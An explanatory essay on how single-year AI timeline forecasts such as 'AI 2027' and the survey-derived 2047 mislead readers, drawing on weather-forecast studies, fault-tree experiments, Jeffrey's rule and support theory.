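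Readers can make a similar mistake by subtracting one milestone's median date from another's. At the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts were about three years apart, but his median for the wait between them was about a year and a quarter. He attributed the difference to adding two distributions with long tails. Someone who had only the two dates would conclude that society would have three years to adjust after AI automated coding, but Lifland thought it would more likely than not have less than half that.

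### The dispute over the title

Critics of the title "AI 2027" argued that naming one year leads readers to think the authors are confident in it, whatever the footnotes contain. One pointed out that in the group's newer forecasts, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 80% intervals for superintelligence both span more than a century. On this view, even "AI 2027–2047" would have understated the uncertainty, though it would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore. Another critic thought that, with medians of 2028 and 2031, the story would more naturally have been set in 2029 or 2030, and that choosing the most likely year was slightly disingenuous.

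Other critics worried that if 2027 passed without superintelligence, the public might dismiss the authors and other people who warn about AI. One long-standing critic of published timelines accused the team of giving up future credibility for short-term attention. *Thoughts on AI 2027* and the discussion around it raised a milder worry, that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and suggested that the authors should have made this prediction somewhere more visible than the first footnote.

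One of the authors replied that it is reasonable to set a story at the mode as long as the mode falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. He said attracting attention had not been an explicit consideration. Kokotajlo said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the gap between the mode and the median.

The percentile rule doesn't narrow the choice much. On Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve, the 15th percentile falls around 2028 and the 85th no earlier than 2037, so the rule would allow him to set a story in any of at least nine years. The group's standard therefore depends mostly on openness about its forecasts, and the group has conceded that its medians weren't prominent. Its chosen year satisfied the percentile rule, but it only partly met the openness condition.

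Some defenders of the title thought better disclosure would have made little difference. In their experience, authors attach a dozen caveats to rough numbers, and readers ignore them all and then complain of false precision. That plausibly describes what happened in January 2026, when the Guardian printed the caveat and wrote the headline anyway. But it's a weak defence of the title. If readers ignore everything else, authors can control what they learn only through the title, so it needs more care than the footnotes.

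A better defence of the title "AI 2027" is that any single year would have had the same problem. One defender argued that if AI progress is dramatic by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have prevented the criticism. Others argued that people who see a real chance of disaster within two years should warn the public about that date even if they think a later one is more likely. They would be choosing an early quantile of their forecast because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. That is reasonable for a warning, but readers need to know that the date isn't a best guess.

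The team could also have left the year out of the title. In an internal survey of possible titles, Kokotajlo's favourites were, in order, "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He liked the first because it echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 set of predictions. In hindsight, he thinks only the third would have been better than the title they used, though its proposed web address also contained 2027. One commenter objected that the third title would have been misleading in a different way, because the scenario is mostly about how and when powerful AI arrives and spends only a few paragraphs on what superintelligence is like.

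Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 had helped draw more attention to the date than the team expected. He thought many people had rightly come to take the possibility of very fast progress more seriously, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

### How the survey arrived at 2047

The research group AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 in several steps from researchers' answers to its 2023 survey. The researchers never agreed on that year, and perhaps few of them would have named it.

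Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative curve, either the years for set probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% or the probabilities for three set years. They had to assume that scientific progress would continue without major disruption. The analysts then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth distribution that starts at zero, usually has a long tail to the right, and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so the analysts chose the one that came closest.

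The analysts next averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's fitted curve gives to arrival by date t, and there are n people, the pooled curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

For machines that outperform humans at every task, the pooled curve reached 50% in 2047. Pooling experts' curves can give a very different date from averaging their medians. Suppose there are only two experts, both with exponential curves, whose medians are 8 and 100 years away. Their medians average 54 years, but the pooled curve reaches 50% after about 22 years, when the first expert gives an 86% chance that the milestone has arrived and the second gives 14%. Neither expert thinks the odds are even at that point, and both would probably object to a headline that attributed the date to them.

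A reader cannot tell from the pooled curve why it is wide. A hundred experts might all hold the same very wide curve because none of them has much idea when the milestone will arrive. Another hundred might each be certain of a date, with their dates scattered just as widely. Averaging gives exactly the same curve for both groups, but only the second group disagrees. Almost everyone in it must be wrong, and it would be worth finding out who is right.

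Readers can't tell from the year 2047 how wide the pooled curve is. In the same survey, the pooled chance that machines would outperform humans at every task reached 10% by 2027. A headline writer who wanted an alarming date could have used 2027, which is also in the survey's results.

The pooled median was also unstable. It was 2047, but in a similar survey a year earlier it had been 2060. That thirteen-year shift would have surprised a reader who took "2047" as a measurement, but it is small for a curve whose early and middle points were already twenty years apart.

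### Why "all occupations" gave 2116

AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled median was 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the pooled median was 2116, although machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

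Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Only the question about all occupations came after respondents had considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in the abstract. This seems at least as good an explanation for the gap as a real belief that the two milestones are seven decades apart. It also means that 2047 depended on one choice of wording, and journalists who reported only that year left out the best evidence of how easily it could have been different.

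### Two dates instead of one

AI Impacts later published a reanalysis of the survey that recommends a different summary. It treats the two questions as measuring roughly the same thing, combines the answers and reports two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers can see that the forecast spans more than half a century. The summary has no central year to quote, although a headline writer could still quote 2048 without mentioning that it is the 20% date.

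Each of the two points is the median of the experts' probabilities for that date. The medians too leave out the disagreement among experts, so the reanalysis reports it separately. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. A reader who knows only that the median for 2048 was 20% therefore knows very little about what any particular researcher thought.

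One objection to this summary is that its late tail is too thin, with only a 20% chance for everything after 2103, including "never". Averaging the experts' probabilities, as the original analysis did, leaves more. The pooled chance for occupations didn't reach 50% until 2116, so it was below 50% in 2103. Even if the chance for tasks had reached 100% by then, weighting the two questions equally would give a combined chance below 75%, leaving more than 25% for later dates or never. The median expert's answer misses this part of the tail because the median is the same whether the most sceptical quarter of respondents give a 25% chance or none.

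The fitted curves may further understate the chance that the milestone arrives very late or never. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks there is a real chance that the milestone never arrives. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years answered about dates at most a few decades away, so their probability by 2103 depends heavily on the type of curve the analysts chose to extend their answers.

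The median still has an advantage, which is that a few respondents who are certain AI will arrive very soon can't move it much, though they can noticeably raise the average probability for an early date. The choice between the two depends on whether a summary should describe a typical expert or give some weight to everyone's view. The average seems safer for planning around very early or very late arrival, because minority opinions differ most from the typical one on those possibilities.

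All these numbers describe what researchers believed in late 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. They still show how analysts reduce thousands of answers to one year, but they are a poor guide to expert opinion now.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, summarises the answers the institute collected between 20 April and 11 May.

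The panel defines AGI more precisely than "every task". In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, so the question can be settled.

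The institute first asked experts for the chance of this happening before 2100, and then for the date if it does. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts forecast a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying those percentages by 80% gives only an approximate overall forecast, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

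| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Unlike a lone median, these figures show roughly how wide the forecast is and give a probability for "not this century". The 20% and 80% dates can also be compared with those from the reanalysis of the 2023 survey. The panel's 20% date is 2039, nine years earlier than the reanalysis's 2048, while the 80% dates are almost the same. This comparison shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much opinion has changed, because the panel's milestone, unlike the survey's, excludes physical work.

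For some questions, the institute doesn't ask for a date. It asked panelists to spread their probability over levels of impact that AI might have by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave 35% to AI being comparable to a technology of the century, such as electricity, 24% to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 11% to the level above that, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30% or so to smaller impacts. The result has no predicted year that a headline writer could extract, and it includes probabilities for smaller impacts as well as dramatic ones.

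The institute also published several measures of how the answers had changed since the summer of 2025, and they give different impressions. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But the average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Someone who thinks two levels almost equally likely can switch their most likely one after a very small change of mind. Reporting only the modes would have made the shift look larger, much as comparing *AI 2027*'s mode with later medians did when journalists wrote about that forecast.

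The panel's forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecast with more than seven months left.

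Even a careful publisher can leave a condition out of a heading. The heading over the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI result gave 2050 as the median forecast, but that is the median only if AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't puts the overall median between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those dates. The superforecasters' median under the same condition was 2047, which was also the year in headlines about the 2023 survey. In the survey, 2047 was the date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, including physical ones, while for the superforecasters it was the date by which AI had roughly a 40% chance of outperforming most professionals at non-physical work.

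## The range readers imagine around a single number

Readers can allow for the chance that a forecast is wrong even when a newspaper prints only a year. Weather forecasts are the easiest way to study whether readers do this, and how much error they allow for, because the forecasts often give a single temperature and most people see them every day.

### A forecast high of 75°F

Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008), in *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, surveyed 1,465 Americans who use weather forecasts. The survey asked respondents to suppose that the forecast high for the next day was 75°F and to say what they thought the actual high would be. Fewer than 5% expected exactly 75°F. About 95% expected a range, and most of them expected the high to be within one or two degrees of the forecast. The most common choice, made by more than 40%, was a range of two degrees either side.

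British students gave similar answers. In *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, Peachey, Schultz and colleagues asked 92 undergraduates in Manchester a version of the question, with a forecast high of 20°C. Only three expected exactly 20°C, and 85 wrote down a range, most often 18–22°C.

The students' favourite range was about right. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, said in 2012 that 89% of its forecast highs for the same day were within 2°C of the actual temperature. The Americans' favourite range was only a little over half as wide, and it looks too narrow. According to ForecastWatch's *Analysis of High Temperature Forecast Accuracy of Consumer Weather Forecasts from 2005-2016* (2017), the average error of a next-day forecast was just under 3°F by 2016. If errors follow a bell curve with that average, only about 40% of them are smaller than 2°F.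 But respondents had to say what the temperature would be, not how sure they were. Two degrees either side is a fair guess if they meant a range that contains the temperature about half the time, but a poor one if they meant a range that nearly always does.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Peachey and colleagues told the same students that the overnight low would be 0°C and asked them to write in what they thought it might be. Half wrote 0°C, although only 3% had expected exactly 20°C in the other question. The 20°C question offered a choice between the exact figure and a range, while the 0°C question had room for only one number, so even someone who expected anything from −2°C to 2°C had to pick one. When asked for the highest and lowest temperatures that wouldn't surprise them, the students gave figures mostly within 5°C of freezing, so they didn't think 0°C was certain.

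When readers of a single number are asked what would surprise them, their answers can even make them look too cautious. The psychologists Savelli and Joslyn asked this question in an experiment described in their later review, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021). People who saw only a single temperature imagined more uncertainty, giving wider limits than people who also saw an 80% interval, so it isn't safe to assume that a single number always sounds too certain.

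Readers also adjust the range to the forecast. In a survey published in 2010, Joslyn and Savelli found that people correctly expect larger errors in forecasts for days further ahead. Some also expected forecasts to be wrong in a particular direction. Similarly, for the 20°C forecast, 39 of the Manchester students gave ranges centred below 20°C and only eight gave ranges centred above it. They may have learned from experience to expect temperatures lower than forecast, since ForecastWatch found that consumer forecasts were generally too warm, though its figures may not apply to Manchester. The question's wording could also explain the imbalance, which nearly disappeared in the question about freezing.

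### Where in the range readers put the probability

Two readers who both imagine a range of 18–22°C can still disagree about how likely 18°C is, because one may think every temperature in the range is equally likely while the other may think 20°C is far more likely than the ends. Most research on this kind of disagreement gives people a range and asks them about the values in it.

Many people picture something like a bell curve, even for things they know nothing about. In *The Perception of Visual Uncertainty Representation by Non-Experts*, Tak, Toet and van Erp (2014) showed 140 people drawings of the uncertain boundary between two layers of earth and asked how likely the boundary was to pass through various points. Most people's answers fitted a roughly normal distribution for all seven styles of drawing. Adding or removing a prominent centre line made no detectable difference.

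In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015), the same researchers asked people how likely the temperature was to exceed a given value, and found that people read temperature ranges as bell-shaped. The style of the graphic affected answers most for values outside the range it showed. People who were less comfortable with numbers imagined flatter curves, with less difference in likelihood between the middle of the range and the ends.

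People are less likely to assume a bell curve when they see only numbers. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of numerical ranges. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose between three descriptions of a range: all values equally likely, central values more likely, or extreme values more likely. Without further clues, they split fairly evenly between the first two, and a few chose the third. More numerate people chose the bell-like description more often, as did people who saw a best estimate and a confidence level along with the range.

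Numeracy had a different effect in Rinne and Mazzocco's *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (2013). They gave 194 students the average annual rainfall of fictitious towns, with a range around it, and asked for the chance that next year's total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. From the three answers, they worked out the rough shape of the curve each student had in mind. The more numerate students were more accurate overall, but also more likely to have a flat curve in mind.

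One possible explanation is that numerate students did quick arithmetic, since the instructions gave them less than 15–20 seconds for an estimate. Suppose a student reads that there is a 95% chance of rainfall within 12 inches of the average, and has to estimate the chance that it is within 6 inches. Rainfall totals cluster around the average, so the right answer is much higher than half of 95%. A student in a hurry might still halve the probability because six is half of twelve.

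| Distance from the average | Bell curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 inches | 38% | 24% |
| Within 6 inches | 68% | 48% |
| Within 9 inches | 86% | 71% |

Students made this kind of mistake more often with 90% and 95% ranges than with ranges that covered less of the probability. That is awkward for AI forecasters, who usually publish intervals of 80% or wider, if they publish any.

Neither *At Home on the Range?* nor the rainfall experiment can show whether people imagine a lopsided curve. All three descriptions in the first paper were symmetrical, and the rainfall questions treated both sides of the average alike. A participant who thought one end of the range was much more likely than the other had no way to report it.

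### Readings that suit the reader

People can also interpret a range to suit themselves. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought most likely. Differences in numeracy or general reasoning ability didn't account for the effect. It shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and the European guidance reports that in one case a graph eliminated it.

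Some readers who are given a best estimate and a range believe one end of the range instead. Johnson and Slovic told Americans that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in one person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one, according to Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Fear and a suspicion that officials play down risks may each explain some of this.

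In *Broad Timelines*, Ord worries that many government ministers who hear a wide AI forecast would take it as permission to believe whichever date they preferred within the credible range. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A minister who sees only "2030" has no stated range to choose from, but can still decide privately that such forecasts usually run late, or that the experts are being cautious.

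### Exact figures as a sign of confidence

The precision of a number can also affect how sure its author seems. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) studied precision as a cue to other people's confidence and found that people preferred advisers who gave precise estimates. If that carries over to AI forecasts, "December 2030" should sound more confident than "2030", and "2030" more confident than "around 2030". But naming a month doesn't show that a forecaster is confident, because a narrow distribution and a very wide one can have the same median.

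Readers have some reason to connect precision with knowledge. A forecaster who can honestly say "between 2029 and 2031" knows more about the date than one who can only say "between 2027 and 2050". But given the same evidence, the wider range is more likely to be right. So when an experimenter asks how certain a forecaster sounds, one person may rate how likely the range is to be right, and another how precisely the forecaster can date the event.

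In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) gave people mock intelligence reports that stated the probability of an event as either one figure or a range. When participants judged the forecasts in hindsight, they tended to blame the source less, and find it more credible, if it had given a range. These were ranges of probability, so they are only loosely comparable to ranges of dates.

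The effect may also depend on whether people think the answer is knowable. A wide range might look like ignorance to readers who believe a good enough expert could work out the answer, while a precise figure might look like bluffing to those who believe the outcome is largely a matter of chance. It isn't clear which view the public takes of the arrival of AI, and an article that introduces someone as a leading forecaster may encourage readers to think an expert can work out the date.

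### Ord's claims about AI dates

Ord claims that if someone summed up Kokotajlo's AI forecast as "4 years", almost everyone would take it to mean something like three to five years. Ord also claims that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened, though academics might hope they would read it as the median.

He offers no data for either claim. If the first is right, the misunderstanding is large. Only a little over a fifth of the probability in Kokotajlo's January curve fell between three and five years after March 2026, when the essay came out. About 30% was earlier, and nearly half was later or never.

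Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, readers who treat the median as a deadline would count about half of the forecasts as failures.

The two claims partly conflict. Someone who understood "three to five years" shouldn't complain until the fifth year is over, while someone who understood a deadline would complain after the fourth. Both could still be true of the same person, because people can expect one thing and feel entitled to another. A passenger may know that the 9:04 train often comes at 9:07 and still complain at 9:05. An experiment would therefore have to measure expectations and blame separately.

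### How far the weather evidence transfers

The weather surveys support part of Ord's first claim, because they show that people put some range around a single number. Readers who allow for error in a forecast of tomorrow's temperature probably also allow for some in a forecast of when a technology years away will arrive.

How readers interpret weather forecasts is a weak guide to how wide a range they would imagine around an AI date. Anyone who follows the weather can compare a forecast with the result every day and learn how large the errors usually are. Readers of AI dates get no such feedback, since the milestone arrives once at most. They probably understand that forecasts get worse further ahead, but they have no experience from which to judge how much worse. A year either side of a four-year forecast may feel generous to someone used to two degrees either side of 75°F. Under the rule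 doctors use for survival times, even a range of two to eight years would cover only about half the cases.

Readers may also imagine a distribution with the wrong shape. A bell curve is a sensible guess for temperature errors, which can go either way by similar amounts, but AI timelines have a long tail of late dates. The study of earth layers suggests that people may still imagine a bell curve when they have no experience to draw on.

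Giving readers a range without a median wouldn't correct the shape of the distribution they imagine. Suppose they learn only that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027, an 80% chance between then and mid-2050, and a 10% chance after that. (His actual 90% date was somewhat after 2050, which would make the errors below larger.) One reader spreads the 80% evenly over the range, and another fits a bell curve to it.

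| Arrival by | Kokotajlo's forecast | Flat reading | Bell-curve reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| December 2030 | 50% | 22% | 19% |
| January 2033 | 63% | 29% | 25% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 43% | 41% |

A reader who imagines a flat curve and one who imagines a bell curve would both put the median around the start of 2039, eight years too late, because both assume a symmetrical distribution and the forecast isn't symmetrical. The dispute over which curve people imagine therefore hardly matters here.

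Rinne and Mazzocco cite more hopeful work by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, which shows that people have accurate intuitions about the distributions of many everyday quantities and can use them to make predictions. Most people have seen building projects and product launches run late, and have seldom seen one finish years early. If they think of an AI date as a launch date, they may imagine a long late tail without any help. They would then be likely to make a different mistake by giving too little probability to early arrival.

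### An experiment to test the claims

Ord's first claim could be tested with a short news item about a fictional forecaster who expects AI to be able to do any job done at a computer "in four years". Each participant would read one version:

- the basic version, with "in four years" and nothing else about timing;
- a version that gives the calendar year, or the month and year;
- a version that says the forecaster sees an even chance of arrival within four years;
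- a version that says "in twenty years", to see whether the imagined range grows in proportion;
- a version about a new railway line opening in four years, to see whether people read AI dates as they read project dates.

Participants would first explain in their own words what the forecaster expects. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* recommends starting with an open question like this, because more specific ones reveal that uncertainty is the subject. For the same reason, each participant should see only one version.

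Readers would then estimate the probability that the forecaster gives to arrival within one, three, five, ten and twenty-five years. Like the rainfall questions, these would show the rough shape of the curve each reader had in mind, but they would also allow for a lopsided curve. Separate questions need to cover the reader's own beliefs, because a reader may understand a forecast perfectly and not believe it.

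It is better to give readers fixed periods and ask for the probability of each than to ask for a 90% range. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained some unknown quantity, such as the population of Spain. When asked how often such ranges would be right, the same people gave much lower figures, around 50% in one example. A narrow range from a reader might therefore mean only that people are bad at producing 90% ranges.

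If Ord's first claim is right, nearly all readers of the basic version would put most of the probability, say 80% or more, between three and five years. With about 400 readers per version, the experiment would measure the share who do so to within about five percentage points. If many readers put a substantial probability beyond ten years, the claim is wrong, and a single date misleads people less than he fears. If the "even chance" version gives much wider curves than the basic one, forecasters could correct much of the misreading by adding those two words.

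Testing the claim about complaining needs a separate group of participants. They would read that the forecaster said "in four years" and that the milestone hasn't arrived. The time since the forecast would vary between participants, for example three and a half, four and a half, five and a half or eight years. Each would say whether the forecaster had been wrong, how much blame they deserved and whether to trust their next forecast. If people treat the date as a deadline, blame should jump between three and a half and four and a half years. If they hear "three to five years", it should jump between four and a half and five and a half. If they understand the date as the median of a wide forecast, they should hardly blame the forecaster at four and a half years, and their doubts should grow only gradually after that.

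## How probability shifts to outcomes the forecaster did not mention

A reader who comes to think an AI milestone is more likely to arrive soon must also think some other outcome is less likely, because the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%. A single-date forecast doesn't specify which outcomes should become less likely. The reader could lower the probability that the milestone arrives in the 2030s, later in the century, or never.

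### Updating on one number

Suppose a reader gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 30% for 2031–2040, 40% for 2041–2100, and 20% for later or never. The reader then accepts a forecast whose median is the end of 2030. Their probability of arrival by that date rises to 50%, and the total for the other three outcomes falls from 90% to 50%. If the forecast doesn't change how likely the reader thinks those three are relative to one another, the probability of each is multiplied by 50/90.

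A more cautious reader might give the forecaster's view the same weight as their own. They would then put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 30%, halfway between their original 10% and the forecaster's 50%, and multiply the probability of each other outcome by 70/90.

| Arrival | Before the forecast | Accepting "50% by 2030" | Giving it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
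| 2041–2100 | 40% | 22.2% | 31.1% |
| Later or never | 20% | 11.1% | 15.6% |

For the first reader, the chance of "later or never" has almost halved, although the forecaster didn't mention that outcome. The chance of very early arrival changes even more. If the reader had given 2% to arrival by the end of 2027, that becomes 10%, because the probability of arrival by any date before the median grows fivefold.

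Philosophers call this method Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain. In the form given in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021), the new probability of any outcome A is

P\*(A) = Σⱼ P(A | Eⱼ) P\*(Eⱼ).

P stands for the old probabilities and P\* for the new ones. The Eⱼ are possibilities that don't overlap and together cover everything, here "arrival by 2030" and "no arrival by 2030". The old probability of "later or never" given no arrival by 2030 was 20/90. Multiplying that by the new 50% probability of no arrival by 2030 gives "later or never" a new probability of 11.1%.

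Jeffrey's rule also makes the smallest possible change to the reader's beliefs, if the measure of change is relative entropy:

D = Σ P\*(x) log(P\*(x) / P(x)), summed over all outcomes x.

D is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old. For the reader who accepts the forecast, D is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). It would have been 0.55 if they had kept "later or never" at 20% and taken all the extra probability from the two middle periods, and 0.64 if they had ruled out "later or never" altogether. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) includes the general result that when someone learns new probabilities for a set of non-overlapping possibilities, the distribution with the lowest relative entropy multiplies the probability of every outcome within the same possibility by the same factor.

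But a small change isn't necessarily a correct one. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) calls it misguided to treat the rule as just a special case of minimizing relative entropy. A plainer justification is that the rule is valid when P(A | Eⱼ) is the same before and after the update, but this condition is also the rule's main limitation. Here, the reader must have learned nothing from the forecast about what would happen after 2030 if the milestone hadn't arrived by then.

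### When the rescaled numbers are right

A reader who trusts a forecaster about 2030 would presumably also trust them about later years, if the reader knew what the forecaster thought. Rescaling then gives the right answer only if the forecaster spreads probability over the years after 2030 in the same proportions as the reader. The two invented forecasters below have the same median, but neither matches the reader's proportions for those later years.

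| Arrival | Rescaled reader | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2031–2040 | 16.7% | 35% | 5% |
| 2041–2100 | 22.2% | 12% | 15% |
| Later or never | 11.1% | 3% | 30% |

Forecaster A thinks the work is on track but could slip by a few years. Forecaster B thinks present methods will either succeed by 2030 or turn out to be a dead end. A reader who knew and trusted all of B's numbers should raise the chance of "later or never" from 20% to 30%. If the same reader sees only B's median, they lower it to 11%.

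Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast was more like A's. He gave 24% to everything after January 2037, while the rescaled reader still gives 33% to everything after 2040. So a reader who rescaled on his median would have given late outcomes more probability than he did, even after cutting their own nearly in half. They couldn't have learned this from the median alone, because it only limits the total for all later outcomes to 50%.

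A reader should also consider how the forecast reached them. *Updating Probabilities* compares updating on the content of a message with updating on having received it, which takes into account what other messages might have come instead. The two methods agree only under strict conditions, which are stricter for Jeffrey's rule than for ordinary updating. If a newspaper asks ten forecasters for their medians and prints only the earliest, the reader sees "50% by 2030" just as they would if it had asked one forecaster at random. But the forecast should change their view less, since the earliest of ten medians will usually be early whatever the evidence. Readers rarely know how an editor chose a forecast, so this is hard to correct for, and giving the forecast half weight may be as good a response as any.

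### Causes missing from a list

Jeffrey's rule describes a reader who keeps track of every outcome, including those the forecaster left out. Experiments suggest that people often don't do this. The best-known evidence comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), which is about cars that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches.

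In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) showed one group of college students a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two more groups saw trees with only three of the six named branches. The researchers warned all the students in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The table shows the average estimates for the full tree and for one of the shortened ones.

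| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not listed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Students who saw the shortened tree should have added the probability of the three missing causes (ignition, starting system and vandalism) to "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%. They gave it 14%. On average, their answers were very close to the 43%, 32%, 12% and 13% produced by deleting the missing branches from the full tree and rescaling the rest to 100%, almost as if the missing causes were impossible. The group whose tree left out the battery, fuel and engine did a little better, giving "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have been 61.1%.

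In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If AI forecasts work the same way, an article that doesn't mention any obstacles to AI could make readers forget particular reasons for delay and also think delay itself is less likely.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Those who saw a shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, although other mechanics' answers implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. This seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing probability into "all other problems", compared with about a sixth in one student group and a quarter in the other. However, there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people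 who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions but still didn't adjust enough. AI researchers may therefore handle a bare date better than the general public does, but still not well.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the missing branches. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. The experiment showed that failing to think of unlisted causes is a problem for judgements of likelihood in general, and that ambiguous categories can add to it.

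The third explanation matters for single-date AI forecasts because trusting the list can be reasonable. If a mechanic's checklist doesn't mention mischief, readers can sensibly conclude that mischief is rare. Readers of an AI forecast may likewise ignore the possibility that the event never happens because the expert didn't mention it. Whether they are right to do so depends on why the expert left it out.

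The comparison with cars probably works better for some AI outcomes than for others. Anyone who reads "AI by 2030" can easily imagine it coming later. An international agreement to slow down, or a technical obstacle that lasts for a century, is more like the missing ignition branch, because readers think of it only if they already know about it. News readers also get less help than the students did, since a headline has no line for "all other outcomes" and no warning that it is incomplete.

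### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of findings like these. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

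P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event more likely when its description lists specific ways it could happen, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking the event. For example, people tend to give "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" a higher probability than "death due to an accident", though both cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less likely.

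Suppose a reader compares "AI by 2030" with "later or never", and each has a support of 3. The reader then gives AI by 2030 a probability of 3/6, or 50%. Now suppose the forecaster replaces "later or never" with "in the 2030s, later this century, after 2100, or never", and the four parts have supports of 2, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 6, so the reader's probability of AI by 2030 falls to 3/9, or 33%, even though the reader has learned no new facts about AI.

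Hints from the experimenter can't explain the whole effect. People might take a longer description as a hint, for example by assuming that drowning is common because the experimenter mentioned it, so Tversky and Koehler let chance pick the question. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples who have a certain number of children, and that number was the last digit of the participant's own phone number. Nobody could have taken that digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

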